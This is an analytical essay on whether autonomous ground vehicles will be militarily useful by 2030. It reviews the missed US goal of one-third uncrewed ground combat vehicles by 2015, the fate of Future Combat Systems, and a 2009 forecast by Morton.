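# Forecasting whether AI will be capable of militarily useful battlefield autonomy by 2030

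## What has to be forecast

Battlefield autonomy is a machine's ability to carry out a military task without a person steering it moment by moment. On land, the machines are mostly uncrewed ground vehicles (UGVs), which include trucks, carriers and small tracked robots. The question is whether, by about 2030, they will be able to move, perceive and act on their own in disordered terrain, against an enemy, well enough for armies to want them. The answer depends heavily on the machine's job and on which milestone counts as success, and forecasts often specify neither.

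One job for a small autonomous vehicle would be to carry ammunition at night to a platoon that is running short. The nearest stock is 10 km behind the platoon, across fields full of shell holes, a wood, and a stream with soft banks. The enemy is jamming, which means flooding the radio frequencies with noise so that links to operators and satellites fail.

Under remote control, a person drives the vehicle from somewhere else while watching its cameras. When the radio goes, it stops wherever it happens to be. (A cable is immune to jamming, but then the vehicle has to trail 10 km of it through a wood.)

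With partial autonomy, the operator marks points on a map and the vehicle drives itself from one to the next. When it meets something its software can't handle, such as a fallen tree, a person steps in, which engineers call an intervention. This works over a good link, but nobody can step in when the link is jammed, so the vehicle's chance of finishing a trip depends mostly on how far it can drive between interventions. If interventions come at random, on average one every *d* kilometres, the chance of covering 10 km without one is e^(−10/*d*). That is 37% at one every 10 km and 82% at one every 50 km, and reaching 95% requires an average of about 195 km between interventions. These figures are rough, because real obstacles cluster at places such as streams and rubble. A vehicle that needs help every 10 km on average would still complete a 2 km demonstration without help about four times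 out of five, so a successful short demonstration is weak evidence that a vehicle can manage longer trips under jamming.

A fully autonomous vehicle completes a delivery with no human to call for help, finding its own way around any obstacles. *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework* (2008), from the US standards agency NIST, defines full autonomy similarly, but only "within a defined scope". People still choose the destination, load the boxes and decide that the trip is worth making.

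Scharre (2015), in *Between a Roomba and a Terminator*, argued that calling a machine autonomous is meaningless unless the task is specified. Scharre thought people were using the word for three separate things: how closely a human controls the machine, how complex the machine is, and what kind of decision it takes over. A landmine is extreme in the first sense, because nobody controls it once it is live, but it is a simple machine. Scharre's preferred standard was "operationally-relevant autonomy", meaning enough to get the job done. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) similarly treats autonomy as delegating a task to a machine, with AI as one means of doing so. The ammunition carrier can therefore be autonomous at driving, dependent on an operator at the stream and unable to unload, all on the same night.

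### Three tasks

Three tasks cover much of what armies want ground robots to do, and they differ a lot in difficulty. A robot succeeds at a task if it is militarily useful, meaning that a commander would choose it over the alternatives given its cost and failure rate.

The supply task is to carry ammunition or other supplies off road. The vehicle succeeds if it gets its load to the right place in time to be useful, often enough that a commander would rather send it than a truck and driver. The required success rate falls as the danger to drivers rises. A vehicle that arrives seven times in ten would be unacceptable on a peacetime exercise but might be worth using on a route where drivers get killed. It hardly needs to recognise an enemy, except to stay out of sight.

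The scouting task is to find and report the enemy under jamming. Besides driving, the machine has to tell a vehicle under netting from a heap of branches, and a real gun from a dummy. It also has to report over a link that the enemy is jamming, so it must store what it finds until a gap opens, or drive back with it. The scout succeeds if its reports arrive while they are still useful and are right often enough for people to act on them. If it constantly raises false alarms, artillery will waste shells on empty targets and people will start ignoring its reports.

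The combat task is to fight in place of soldiers, such as by holding a trench or clearing a building. A unit has to be willing to send the machine where it would otherwise send people, and the machine has to do the job without shooting its own side, civilians or soldiers trying to surrender. A robot whose gun is aimed and fired by a distant soldier does not count, however useful it is, because that is remote control.

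Machines will probably become capable of these tasks in the order given, since a scout needs what a carrier needs and a fighting vehicle needs most of what a scout needs. One exception is a stationary gun that fires at whatever crosses a line, which needs no driving skill. Landmines did the same job long before AI.

### Why land is harder than air or sea

In Breaking Defense's *What to expect from military AI in 2030*, published in November 2025, Joshua Wallin of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, said autonomy is easier in the air, a little harder at sea, and "has been very difficult" on the ground. The ranking was similar in 2015, when Scharre wrote that aircraft could already carry out surveillance without communications and that undersea vehicles could already work without direct supervision. Ground vehicles could follow a leader in a convoy, he wrote, but could "not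 quite yet" find their way through cluttered surroundings without communications.

Part of the reason is the number of obstacles. The Australian Army Research Centre's *Overcoming Challenges for Strategic Advantage* points out that an aircraft or a ship can cross most of its route without constantly attending to obstacles, while an army may have to cross swamp, forest and town within a short distance. Holes are especially hard to detect. A tree reflects a laser pulse back to the vehicle, but a ditch seen from a low sensor is mostly a gap in the data, and robots drive into ditches and puddles that their software did not class as obstacles.

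An off-road vehicle also has to predict how the ground will affect its wheels. *AlphaTruck* (Rana, Thorpe and colleagues, 2026) describes a small off-road truck whose software plans two seconds ahead, or 20 metres at its top autonomous speed of 10 metres a second. The software has to predict how the truck will brake and turn over that distance. Dirt and vegetation change how the tyres slip, and ruts shift the load from wheel to wheel. The team still tests on real ground because a faithful simulation would need tyre and soil measurements that are hard to get and differ from site to site.

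People are harder for software to deal with than mud. The Australian Army Research Centre contrasts a fighter jet, which can do little more than fly and shoot, though sometimes in surprising ways, with a person on foot, who can throw something, lie down or fake a surrender. Software has to tell a child with a ball from a soldier with a grenade, and it has to do so among civilians, who have no counterpart in the open sea or sky. Towns, hills and thick forest also block radio signals, even when no enemy is jamming them.

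A ground vehicle has the advantage that it can stop when its software can't handle a situation. NIST noted that a drone may only be able to use an emergency stop while it is on the ground. But a ground vehicle that stops in a field with a load of ammunition has failed to deliver it, and somebody will see the vehicle when the sun comes up.

Unlike a farm robot, a military robot faces an enemy who adapts to it. *Challenges and Characteristics of Intelligent Autonomy for Internet of Battle Things* (Kott, 2018) describes the battlefield as "intentionally hostile and not merely randomly dangerous". For example, an enemy who has watched the carrier go around one ditch can dig another on the detour. A success rate measured in spring may therefore be a poor guide to performance that autumn.

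### What Kott and Stump thought it would take

Kott, of the US Army Research Laboratory, then listed what machines would need to cope with all this, and Kott and Stump (2019) expanded the list in *Intelligent Autonomous Things on the Battlefield*. Four of their requirements bear directly on the three tasks: learning from few examples, running on little power, working with broken communications and resisting deception. They wrote that meeting them was "far beyond the current state of AI". That was a fair description in 2019 but is now out of date. A photograph in the Army Research Laboratory's *Army partnerships prepare academia for industry success in ground autonomy* (2026) shows Stump at a field experiment on a company's ground autonomy software in June 2024. The list of requirements has held up better, though progress on the four has been uneven.

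Learning from few examples was on the list because tactics and surroundings change constantly, so a machine may see something new only a handful of times, with nobody to label it. Image recognition in that period was developed on ImageNet, a vast set of hand-labelled pictures, each with one main subject, whereas objects on a battlefield can be half hidden in rubble. Driving software has made real progress. The software from RACER, an off-road programme at the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, adapts to new terrain in about a day, where older systems took weeks of retraining, according to Defence Blog's *DARPA completes RACER autonomous vehicle testing*. AlphaTruck adjusts while it drives. Its trained network stays fixed, while the software keeps re-estimating a small set of numbers that describe how the truck is handling. These results are about terrain, and they don't show whether a machine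 could learn a new enemy tactic from two examples.

Low power mattered because batteries are small and because a machine at the front can't rely on a distant data centre when the enemy will interfere with the link. This demand has eased the most. Rana and colleagues, some of them from the same Army laboratory, report that full-size research vehicles carry a 64-core processor and four graphics cards, drawing roughly 7 kilowatts. AlphaTruck does its sensing, mapping and planning on one small computing module, drives itself at 6 to 10 metres a second, and costs about $9,000. It weighs only 11 to 13 kg, so it can't carry much ammunition. In the field, hot weather slowed its processor enough to cause navigation failures, direct sun washed out the camera image, and a rollover broke exposed sensors before the team fitted a roll cage.

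Under broken communications, machines have to function and cooperate over links that are intermittent or fail outright. Inside Unmanned Systems' *DARPA's RACER Program Crosses Finish Line* reports that RACER ended with software that lets a single vehicle drive off road without satellite navigation. AlphaTruck's emergency stop cuts the motor as soon as the radio link drops. This is sensible for a research team, but on the ammunition run it would let the enemy halt every vehicle at once. Removing the feature is easy, but someone then has to accept a vehicle that nobody can stop, and trials with a working safety link provide only part of the information that person would want.

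Progress on driving helps least with resisting deception. AlphaTruck's trials included rocks, roots and heat, but no opponent. By 2019, researchers had shown that slightly altered images could fool a trained classifier, that the attack worked on physical objects, and that an attacker needed no inside knowledge of the system. Kott and Stump worried even more about an enemy planting malicious software on the machine itself.

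### Four dates

Even if all of this is solved, battlefield autonomy could be said to have "arrived" on any of at least four dates, which can be many years apart.

The capability date is the year in which a machine can first do the task reliably. Defence planners usually approach it through technology readiness levels (TRLs), a nine-step maturity scale. *Appendix VIII*, from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes the scale as running from basic research at level 1, through laboratory demonstrations at around level 4, to successful use in the intended environment at level 9. Most arguments about unmanned ground vehicles (UGVs) concern the upper levels. The Defense Acquisition University's *Extract from the Defense Acquisition Guidebook* (2023) defines level 6 as a prototype that works in a relevant environment, which may be simulated, and level 7 as a prototype in an operational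 environment. Level 8 is the finished system, qualified by test, and level 9 is that system proven on missions.

The scale is useful, but people read too much into it. The guidebook extract warns that a level measures maturity, not how likely a technology is to reach the next level, so "level 6 today" is not a forecast. A level also applies to a technology in a particular use, so the National Research Council's *Technology Development for Army Unmanned Ground Vehicles* (2002) estimated readiness for specific vehicle systems. Level 8 assumes "expected conditions", so an inventive enemy who creates unexpected ones can in effect move a finished system back down the scale.

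Systems become capable before testing can prove it, sometimes long before. To show with 95% confidence that a carrier fails on fewer than one run in a hundred, testers need about 300 consecutive successful runs. For the 10 km ammunition route, that is 3,000 km of driving, and it covers only one type of terrain and one type of jamming. After a substantial software update, the failure rate is uncertain again. The Department of Defense's guidebook also lists requirements too vague to test and "black box" components whose behaviour in untried situations is unknown. The Pentagon's dedicated procedures for operational testing of such systems, *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), took effect only in December 2024.

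The fielding date is the year in which ordinary units have the machine in large numbers. It depends on budgets, factories, mechanics and training as much as on software. In December 2026, RACER's driving software was already finished, but the US Army was still preparing to test supply robots in the cold at Camp Ripley, Minnesota, according to *US Army to test robots for hauling supplies in the Arctic* (Peck, 2026). An army at war may buy thousands of machines before it knows how well they work.

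The last thing to forecast is permission, the date from which law and policy let a commander use the machine on its own. Permission is fairly easy to get for an unarmed carrier. Under the US rules that the Department of Defense described in 2025, weapons that select and engage targets themselves need senior approval before development and again before fielding. What a machine is allowed to do in a trial can differ from what it is able to do. Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon tests pack hunting with autonomous war robots* reports that in October 2026 DARPA sent four vehicles across rolling ground in Kentucky to hunt for a simulated enemy as a team, with a human operator required to approve any engagement. Because of that requirement, the trial could not show how well the vehicles would have chosen targets alone.

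What "by 2030" means depends on the task and on which date is being forecast. For the supply task, capability by 2030 depends on whether driving skills that already exist in some form will hold up over 10 km of bad ground at night without a communications link. Fielding by 2030 depends largely on whether armies place orders in the next two or three years. For scouting, the difficult date is probably the date of proof, since a convincing test needs an opponent who hides and deceives as well as a real one. The dates are furthest apart for combat. A machine could become capable in 2029 and remain unproven and forbidden well into the 2030s, or a government with looser rules could field one in 2028 that doesn't work very well. Two people could agree on all these dates and still give opposite answers to whether autonomous ground combat will be here by 2030, because they count different dates as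 its arrival.

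## The US target of one-third uncrewed ground combat vehicles by 2015

In 2000 the US Congress set a goal that one-third of the Army's new ground combat vehicles be uncrewed by 2015. The Army missed the goal almost completely. Senior people in the Army and the arms industry had called the date feasible, but by 2002 a committee of engineers had explained fairly precisely why it wasn't, at least for vehicles that drove themselves.

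### How a senator's idea became law

The idea came from John Warner, a Virginia Republican who chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee. According to Inside Defense, he told the defence secretary at a budget hearing that he wanted a third of tactical aircraft and ground combat vehicles to be uncrewed within ten years. By March 2000 he had moved the deadline for ground vehicles to 2015 but kept 2010 for aircraft that strike deep inside enemy territory.

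Warner's reasons concerned casualties and recruitment, and had little to do with the state of robotics. According to Government Executive's *Senate chairman pushes unmanned warfare* (2000), he pointed out that the US had just fought over Kosovo without a combat death, and he thought the public would never again accept losses like those in Korea or Vietnam. He also hoped that advanced equipment would attract recruits. He compared his proposal to firing a shotgun "into the heavens to get somebody's attention", and conceded that the dates were a challenge.

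The people who would have to buy and build the vehicles were encouraging. Paul Hoeper, the Army's head of weapons buying, said developing them by 2015 would not be a problem, though learning to use them well would be. Philip Condit, Boeing's chief executive, thought the technology would come fairly quickly and that paying for production would be the hard part. Kent Kresa, his counterpart at Northrop Grumman, wrote an article in support, which Warner had reprinted in the Congressional Record (2000). Nearly all of Kresa's evidence came from air warfare, such as the rise in cruise missiles' share of strikes from 6% in the first four days of the 1991 Gulf War to 72% in a four-day campaign against Iraq in 1998. That rise has no bearing on whether a ground vehicle can detect obstacles such as ditches. Both executives ran companies that were developing uncrewed aircraft.

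In May 2000 the Senate Armed Services Committee (2000) added $246.3 million to the defence bill for Warner's initiative. In Section 220 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2001, Congress then made it "a goal of the Armed Forces" to field "unmanned, remotely controlled technology" so that "by 2015, one-third of the operational ground combat vehicles are unmanned".

The target was weaker than it sounds. Congress required a report by the end of January 2001, with cost estimates running to 2030, and reserved $100 million for joint programmes with DARPA, but it set no penalty for missing the 2015 date. It also didn't require autonomy. The definitions covered remotely controlled vehicles as well as autonomous and semi-autonomous ones, so the Army could have met the target with soldiers driving every vehicle by radio. The one-third share applied only to vehicles bought through Future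 Combat Systems, the Army's planned replacement for its tanks and fighting vehicles, and so excluded the thousands of tanks already in service.

The goal became broader as people repeated it. In 2002 the National Research Council described it as a mandate covering one in three of all future Army systems. Popular Science's *Robots Go to War* (2005) applied it to all operational ground vehicles, and Future Intelligence's *Robot warriors take over the battlefield* (2006) described it as a third of US fighting strength. *Senators love robots* (2006), a post on Military.com, remarked that nobody had expected the goal to be met literally. Warner's number is probably best read as a way of applying pressure. The actual forecasts were the assurances from Hoeper, Condit and Kresa that the technology would be ready.

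### What the engineers expected

The Army asked the National Research Council to assess its ground robots. The council's committee could find no specific operational requirements for ground robots in Future Combat Systems, so it invented four example vehicles and estimated when the technology for each would be ready.

| Example system | Job | Who controls it | Estimated date for readiness level 6 |
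|---|---|---|---|
| Searcher | Climbs stairs and searches buildings and tunnels | An operator, at every move | 2005 |
| Donkey | Carries supplies for a small unit | Follows a leader, or finds its own way to a chosen point | 2009 |
| Wingman | Scouts and gives fire support alongside a crewed vehicle | Carries out an assigned mission without further guidance | 2015 |
| Hunter-Killer | Finds and attacks the enemy as part of a robot team | Acts on its own while exchanging orders and data over a network | 2025 |

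The Donkey corresponds to the supply task, the Wingman mostly to scouting and the Hunter-Killer to combat. The dates are US fiscal years and refer to prototypes that work in a relevant environment, not fielded vehicles. The National Research Council committee called the dates optimistic, since they assumed that developers would fill every technical gap on time and left out weapons and other equipment that would need separate development. On these estimates, the first convincing Wingman prototype would appear in the year Congress wanted robots to make up a third of the fleet. So it was already clear 13 years before the deadline that autonomous combat vehicles would not be ready in time to meet the goal, and that only remotely controlled ones could have met it.

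The biggest gap was perception, the sensors and software a vehicle uses to detect what is around it. Nobody had evaluated off-road perception in unknown terrain, at night, in bad weather or in smoke. The committee found no evidence that a vehicle could drive itself cross-country in combat at a useful speed over a useful distance. Perception software could not reliably detect obstacles, and was worst at detecting holes. The Donkey would have to avoid rocks and holes at 40 km/h, day or night, and identify which bushes it could push through. The Wingman would have to avoid obstacles at 100 km/h.

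Speed makes perception much harder. In AFCEA's *Perception Guides the Future of Automatons*, Clinton Kelly, an engineer who worked on the study, says that a Humvee travelling at 8 to 16 km/h can stop within about 8 metres and only has to avoid obstacles at least 30 cm across. By his figures, at 64 km/h it needs about 34 metres to stop and may have to avoid obstacles as small as 10 cm. At the higher speed, the smallest dangerous obstacle therefore looks at least 13 times smaller to the camera at the distance where the vehicle must notice it. A longer lens would magnify the obstacle but narrow the view, and a vehicle that may have to swerve needs a wide view.

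Better cameras alone would not have been enough, because software for tactical behaviour, such as moving stealthily, was in its infancy and vehicles had no dependable way to detect that they were lost. Developers also lacked standard ways to measure perception, so they couldn't tell whether they were using the best algorithms. The committee expected the hardest technical problem to be making all the parts work together in one vehicle. It also gave lower ratings to technologies that had looked good in trials, because developers had mostly run those trials in good weather on known ground, with the difficult obstacles removed and no enemy interference.

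The committee's dates have held up unevenly. Small remotely driven robots were at work in Iraq by 2004, so the estimate for the Searcher was about right. The Donkey is harder to judge, because the Army was slow to field supply robots but a working prototype may still have existed by 2009. The nearest match to the Hunter-Killer is DARPA's team-hunting trial in Kentucky, held about a year after the committee's date. DARPA required human approval for any engagement, but the committee had thought total autonomy unlikely even in the far term and had advised the Army not to aim for it. However, the committee's full specification, which included speeds of 120 km/h and 30 days on standby, was much tougher than the trial.

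### What happened to Future Combat Systems

Future Combat Systems was supposed to link crewed and uncrewed vehicles through an advanced wireless network. In a RAND Corporation review, Gordon (2012) described it as the largest and most ambitious acquisition the Army had ever planned. Future Intelligence put the cost at $127 billion in 2006. The Army hoped to start fielding it as early as 2010.

In April 2002 the lead contractor asked industry for proposals for three ground robots: a small scout that a soldier could carry; the Mule, a one-ton vehicle for scouting or supply; and the Armed Reconnaissance Vehicle, a six-ton machine with a gun and missiles in a turret. The National Research Council committee saw no basis for including highly autonomous vehicles in the first version of the programme. An Army task force, which included the committee's chair and three of its members, thought the Army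 could add a follower vehicle by 2009 and networked autonomous vehicles by 2025.

Remotely controlled vehicles would have satisfied Section 220, but the Army wanted much more autonomy. Kelly said that the Mule and the Armed Reconnaissance Vehicle would have to cooperate with other machines autonomously, which was far beyond the state of the art. The Army was trying to become lighter and easier to supply, and remote control would have defeated much of that purpose, because moving a driver from the vehicle to a control station doesn't shrink the force. The National Research Council committee expected that, without progress in perception and tactical skills, each robot would need about four people to operate and maintain it. It did not expect the ratio of people to robots to approach one to one until 2025 or later.

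Robots were also a small part of the budget, at less than 4%. *Autonomy hampering battlefield robots* quotes an Army official, Yakovac, as saying that $500 million would go to ground robots out of a five-year budget of about $13.7 billion, apparently for the whole programme. The Army initially postponed the heaviest robots because of their cost, then moved them forward again. It planned to use the same navigation unit, which combined a laser scanner with a camera, in robots of every size. This would have avoided duplicated work, but a delay to that unit could have held up all the robots.

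The Pentagon cancelled the programme in 2009. Defence secretary Robert Gates objected mainly to its crewed vehicles. Their designers had counted on light weight and good information to make up for thinner armour, and Gates thought they had not learned enough from Iraq and Afghanistan. He also disliked the contractor's fee terms. The GAO, which audits federal programmes for Congress, had warned for years that the Army had begun full development with immature technologies and unsettled requirements. Later programmes took over some of the work, but the Mule and the Armed Reconnaissance Vehicle never reached ordinary units.

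The robots that reached soldiers were mostly small, remotely driven machines for dealing with bombs. Roadside bombs caused more than 70% of US casualties in Iraq, according to the Heritage Foundation, and the Pentagon wanted to get portable robots to its disposal teams as quickly as possible. Keller (2009), in *The time has come for military ground robots*, noted that bomb disposal had been the main use of military ground robots until very recently. Keller also thought Future Combat Systems was building momentum for large-scale production, though the article appeared in May 2009, a month after Gates had announced his cuts. Another author relied on the same plans that year in a forecast for 2030. By 2015 the Army's fleet was nowhere near one-third uncrewed. An article published by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, later listed the target among the many modernisation goals the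 military had missed.

### Why the Army missed the target

Immature autonomy mattered, even though Congress hadn't asked for autonomy, because an uncrewed combat vehicle was rarely worth having without it. The Army already used remotely driven vehicles to clear mines, and under Section 220 it could have fitted cameras and radios to a third of its new combat vehicles. But a remotely driven vehicle depends on a radio link, needs an operator somewhere else and, on the evidence of 2002, needs more technicians than a crewed vehicle.

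The most direct cause of the missed target was the failure of Future Combat Systems. Congress had counted only vehicles bought through that programme, so its cancellation removed both the robots and the crewed vehicles that were to make up the other two-thirds. Better management, starting with a decision about what the robots should do, might well have put some into service by 2015. The Army still hadn't made that decision in 2002, eight years before it hoped to field them. But better management probably wouldn't have produced an autonomous combat vehicle in time. The National Research Council didn't expect the Hunter-Killer until 2025, even assuming a dedicated and properly funded effort.

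The wars in Iraq and Afghanistan gave the Army more urgent things to buy, which helped Gates make his case. They also showed that an army can field robots quickly when the need is clear. The first small robots went to Afghanistan to search caves for weapons, and others were in Iraq by April 2004. They had a narrow job that an operator could do by remote control, and losing a robot was better than losing a bomb technician. If a reliable self-driving combat vehicle had been available, the wars would probably have created demand for it too, since convoys were driving over the same bombs.

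These causes matter to different degrees for different tasks. The committee estimated that a supply carrier would be feasible six years before the deadline, so its absence in 2015 looks mostly like a failure of planning and purchasing. Autonomous scouting was barely feasible by then at best. Combat robots needed another decade of research regardless of what the Army decided to buy.

### Whether the goal sped up research

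The goal did direct some money and attention to the problem, including the $100 million for DARPA's joint programmes. Popular Science presented the semi-autonomous robots in Future Combat Systems as a consequence of the law. DARPA cited the goal as a reason for its desert races for driverless vehicles, which began in 2004.

It is hard to know how much of this would have happened anyway. The Army and DARPA already had an agreement on Future Combat Systems when Congress passed Section 220, and Army leaders wanted lighter forces for their own reasons. The money also doesn't seem to have gone where it was most needed. The National Research Council committee found that the Army had concentrated on demonstrations and neglected perception beyond basic sensors. Kelly complained that robotics funding came in bursts, peaking at about $5 million a year, and that much of it was scattered across many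 institutions. He believed that one dedicated team with $10 million a year for five years could produce militarily useful technology. That forecast was hopeful too, but the sum was far less than the $500 million planned for ground robots in Future Combat Systems.

The goal probably sped up research a little, but it may also have done some harm by encouraging the Army to plan vehicles around technology that didn't exist. It was too weak to show whether a binding target would work. In 2006 Warner's committee proposed a stricter rule in its version of the next defence bill, which *Senators love robots* quoted. Officials would have to certify that an uncrewed system could not meet a programme's requirements before developing a new crewed one. That rule would apply each time the Pentagon started a programme, whereas officials could put off acting on a 2015 target for years before having to admit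 they would miss it.

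## A 2009 forecast for 2030 and the record of such forecasts

Morton (2009), in *The Role of Intelligent Machines on the Future Battlefield, Circa 2030*, largely accepted the US Army's plans for 2015 and looked 15 years further ahead. Morton was working for the New Zealand Army, which helped pay for the research, and submitted it as a master's thesis at Massey University. He concluded that AI would be good enough by 2030 to allow "militarily useful performance" on land, and he expected machines to outnumber soldiers on the battlefield by then.

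Morton's master's thesis has no official standing, but he explained his reasoning step by step. The dates he forecast for several milestones have now passed, so readers can see which steps have failed.

### Extrapolating from zero

Morton defined an intelligent machine as a mobile, uncrewed machine that is at least semi-autonomous and can choose and carry out its own course of action. He considered only ground machines and left out fixed guns and pure software. By his count, the US Army had about 5,000 robots in Iraq, three of them armed, but none qualified because all were remotely controlled. He found no intelligent machines in service with any country's ground forces.

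He extrapolated from changes already under way, using mostly qualitative evidence such as news reports, military documents, manufacturers' presentations and interviews with robotics experts. He listed the reasons armies would want such machines, chiefly fewer casualties, and the obstacles, such as cost, AI's limitations and the question of who would be responsible for a machine's mistakes. He then put both on a timeline from 2007 to 2030, along with other people's dated predictions, and judged how they would balance by then. He did not weight the reasons or assign probabilities to the outcomes. He called his choice of 2030 a "semi-informed 'pluck'", though he later found other forecasters who treated that year as a turning point.

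Morton had no past trend in intelligent machines to extrapolate, because none were in service, so he relied largely on other people's promises. A few entries on his timeline are real trends, such as the growth in computer speed, but most of the technology entries are targets that somebody had an interest in announcing. Japan's government expected a robot in every home by 2015, and South Korea's expected the same by 2020. The US Army expected its first complete Future Combat Systems brigade in 2015 and 15 of them by 2030, but the Pentagon cancelled the programme in 2009, the year of Morton's forecast. Morton quoted Congress's one-third goal accurately in a footnote, but in the main text he wrongly described it as a Pentagon order covering all military ground vehicles.

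Morton knew how wrong such forecasts could be. He reprinted a scene from *The Automated Battlefield*, a 1986 book by Frank Barnaby, in which two industrialised countries are at war in 1995. Small pilotless aircraft knock out about half of an invading tank force, and then six-wheeled robot vehicles attack the rest with missiles. Morton thought Barnaby had overrated AI, as many writers did at the time, and had wrongly assumed that the Cold War would continue. Part of the scene has since happened, nearly 30 years late. Small drones have destroyed a great many tanks in Ukraine, though most had a human pilot. Self-driving missile vehicles have not yet done anything similar.

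AI forecasters as a group may not have been much worse in the past. AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts, found in its *Guide to pages on AI timeline predictions* that predictions have looked fairly similar over the decades, apart from a handful of very early ones that were somewhat optimistic.

One of Morton's better arguments was that new technology often starts out worse than what it is meant to replace, so somebody has to pay for it through what he called a nurture period. If consumers bought robots in large numbers, motors, sensors, processors and batteries would get cheaper, and armies could use the same parts. Otherwise defence budgets would have to cover the cost, and armies might give up on robots. For comparison, he noted that putting one US service member into Iraq cost close to $400,000 in 2005. Household robots never got far beyond vacuum cleaners and lawnmowers,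 but phones, games consoles and hobby drones made many of the same parts cheap.

### The argument about AI

Morton's case that AI would be ready in time comes down to four steps:

1. Published guesses for when AI will surpass humans in general fall into three bands: up to 2029, from 2030 to 2080, and 2081 or later.
2. Most of the guesses are in the middle band, which begins in the year of the forecast.
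3. Such AI will arrive piece by piece, as machines overtake people at one mental function after another.
4. By 2030, therefore, machines will match or beat people at a large share of these functions, and that will be enough to cope with land warfare.

The guesses came from a web page called Acceleration Watch, which collected predictions about the "technological singularity", the point at which AI overtakes human intelligence. Lists like this are weak evidence, because people who doubt that the event will happen seldom publish a date for it. AI Impacts' *List of Analyses of Time to Human-Level AI*, for example, leaves out a man called Mitchell, who had made a bet on the subject, because it was unclear whether he expected AI to arrive at all. The dates on that list vary widely. In 2007 Peter Voss predicted human-level AI in less than ten years, and probably less than five. In 2009 Shane Legg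 predicted 2028, while Hans Moravec said only that it would come well before 2050.

Sorting the guesses into bands hides most of the information in them. The middle band covers 51 years, so a majority inside it could mean that the typical guess for human-surpassing AI was 2035 or 2075. Morton appealed to the average of the predictions but never gave a figure. In AI Impacts' *Update on all the AI predictions*, the median for individual predictions since 2000 is 2042, close to the results of formal surveys of researchers. That is early in the band but still 12 years too late to support the 2030 forecast.

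The argument depends on AI arriving gradually, with much of it in place well before the process is complete. Morton took this idea from John Koza, a Stanford computer scientist. The idea has held up well, as machines have overtaken people at one task after another, and very unevenly.

The weak point is the move from "many functions" to "enough functions". A robot that lacks one necessary skill fails at the task, however many others it has. Suppose machines have mastered 80% of all mental functions and a military task needs ten of them. If the ten were a random draw, the chance that machines had mastered every one would be 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. The draw isn't random, since engineers work on whatever is holding them up, but a great deal depends on which functions machines master first. Morton took his list of functions from an encyclopedia's definition of intelligence, which includes calculating,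 reasoning, memory, fluent language and adjusting to new situations, but not seeing or moving.

Morton had just concluded that AI would cope with land warfare by 2030, but his next passage, on machine vision, undermines that conclusion. He thought sensors were already good enough but software could not make sense of what they picked up, and he noted that vision takes up about a third of the human brain. His evidence of progress was DARPA's Urban Challenge, in which cars drove themselves through streets with traffic, and a Massey University project to build a robot that would find its way around kiwifruit orchards and pick the good fruit. Unlike the orchard robot, a battlefield machine has to find an enemy that is trying to hide. Donald Bailey, an image-processing specialist, had told him that a change of shape, size or colour was enough to confuse the software of the time. Morton concluded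 that machine vision needed "considerable development" before autonomous battlefield machines could become a reality, and he gave no date for it.

Morton suggested that people could study surveillance pictures and mark the enemy's positions for the robots, or that a powerful central computer could build a simplified digital model of the battlefield. Either would make the robots' job much easier, but both need a working radio link. He wrote that a machine cut off by jamming would be stuck unless it had both the intelligence and the authority to act alone. Armies would therefore have to develop links that resist jamming, tolerate occasional paralysis or accept real autonomy.

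Telling fighters from civilians looked harder still, because it involves judging what a person intends. Morton proposed that robots might fire only after an enemy had fired on them, carry non-lethal weapons, or work beside soldiers who could make the decision. He admitted that the first two would give the initiative to the enemy.

He answered these doubts with what he called the "Two Legs" principle, which also came from his interview with Bailey. It holds that if humans can do something, it is possible, and the rest is engineering. This is a good argument that a robot will one day be able to cross a ploughed field in the dark, but it doesn't help estimate when.

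### The forecast so far

The table below scores Morton's main conclusions and some of the milestones he borrowed from others. The verdicts on 2030 are provisional because 2030 is four years away.

| Forecast | Due | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A third of US military ground vehicles uncrewed | 2015 | Missed by a wide margin |
| First complete Future Combat Systems brigade | 2015 | Missed; the Pentagon cancelled the programme |
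| Semi-autonomous machines capable of many infantry missions | 2015 | Missed |
| Autonomous hunter-killer machines developed | 2025 | Partly met: vehicles have hunted as a team in a trial, with a person approving any attack |
| Computer processors as fast as the human brain | 2030 | Met early, on a rough count |
| Self-driving cars common, and more reliable than people by orders of magnitude | 2030 | Partly met: robotaxis work without drivers in some cities but are a small share of traffic |
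| Machines outnumber soldiers on the battlefield | 2030 | Very unlikely |
| Machines have a high degree of autonomy, including some decisions to kill | 2030 | Partly met for driving, much less so for ground combat |
| Machines still unable to win over civilians and gather intelligence from them | 2030 | Doubt about conversation overtaken; the job itself largely untried |
| Machines still incapable of creative thought | 2030 | Wrong |

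The claim that machines would outnumber soldiers is the furthest from coming true. Morton reasoned that armies would need people only for command and for a shrinking set of jobs that machines couldn't do, so machines would make up the rest of the force. He didn't base the claim on prices or production rates. Even in Ukraine, machines don't come close to outnumbering soldiers by his definition, which excludes aircraft and remotely driven vehicles. Most of the ground robots there are remotely driven.

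Morton's forecast about autonomy was more moderate. He expected people to stay involved in a "minimal, managerial-type capacity", especially in combat. DARPA's Kentucky trial roughly fits that description, but it involved only four vehicles, while he was describing how modern armies would normally operate.

Morton thought self-driving cars mattered because the skills for driving in a city would carry over to the battlefield, and because a public that trusted robot cars would more readily accept robot soldiers. He relied on a newspaper prediction that robotic vehicles would beat human drivers by "orders of magnitude", which means at least a hundredfold. Robotaxis can be useful without improving on human drivers by nearly that much. They also drive on roads with maps and lane markings, so their success is weak evidence that a supply robot could cross fields and woods.

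He did better on the order in which machines would take over military jobs. He expected supply to become one of the largest users of robots, scouting to be among the first, and close combat to be the last job people gave up, apart from command. That ranking still looks right. He also thought military conservatism would keep progress slow unless a large, long war broke out between advanced armies. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 led to such a war, which has pushed ground robots into use much faster than peacetime planning did.

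### Language before rough ground

Morton expected that machines would still be unable to deal with civilians or think creatively by 2030, so people would keep doing both. A robot on patrol was unlikely to build a rapport with villagers, win their support and learn anything useful from them, because social and emotional intelligence was among the hardest things to program. He did mention CyberLover, a Russian program that posed as a woman in online chat rooms to extract personal information. Commanders need creative thought to surprise an enemy or to improvise when a plan collapses. Researchers had no satisfactory account of how people do this, so he expected machines to stay out of any significant tactical or strategic planning.

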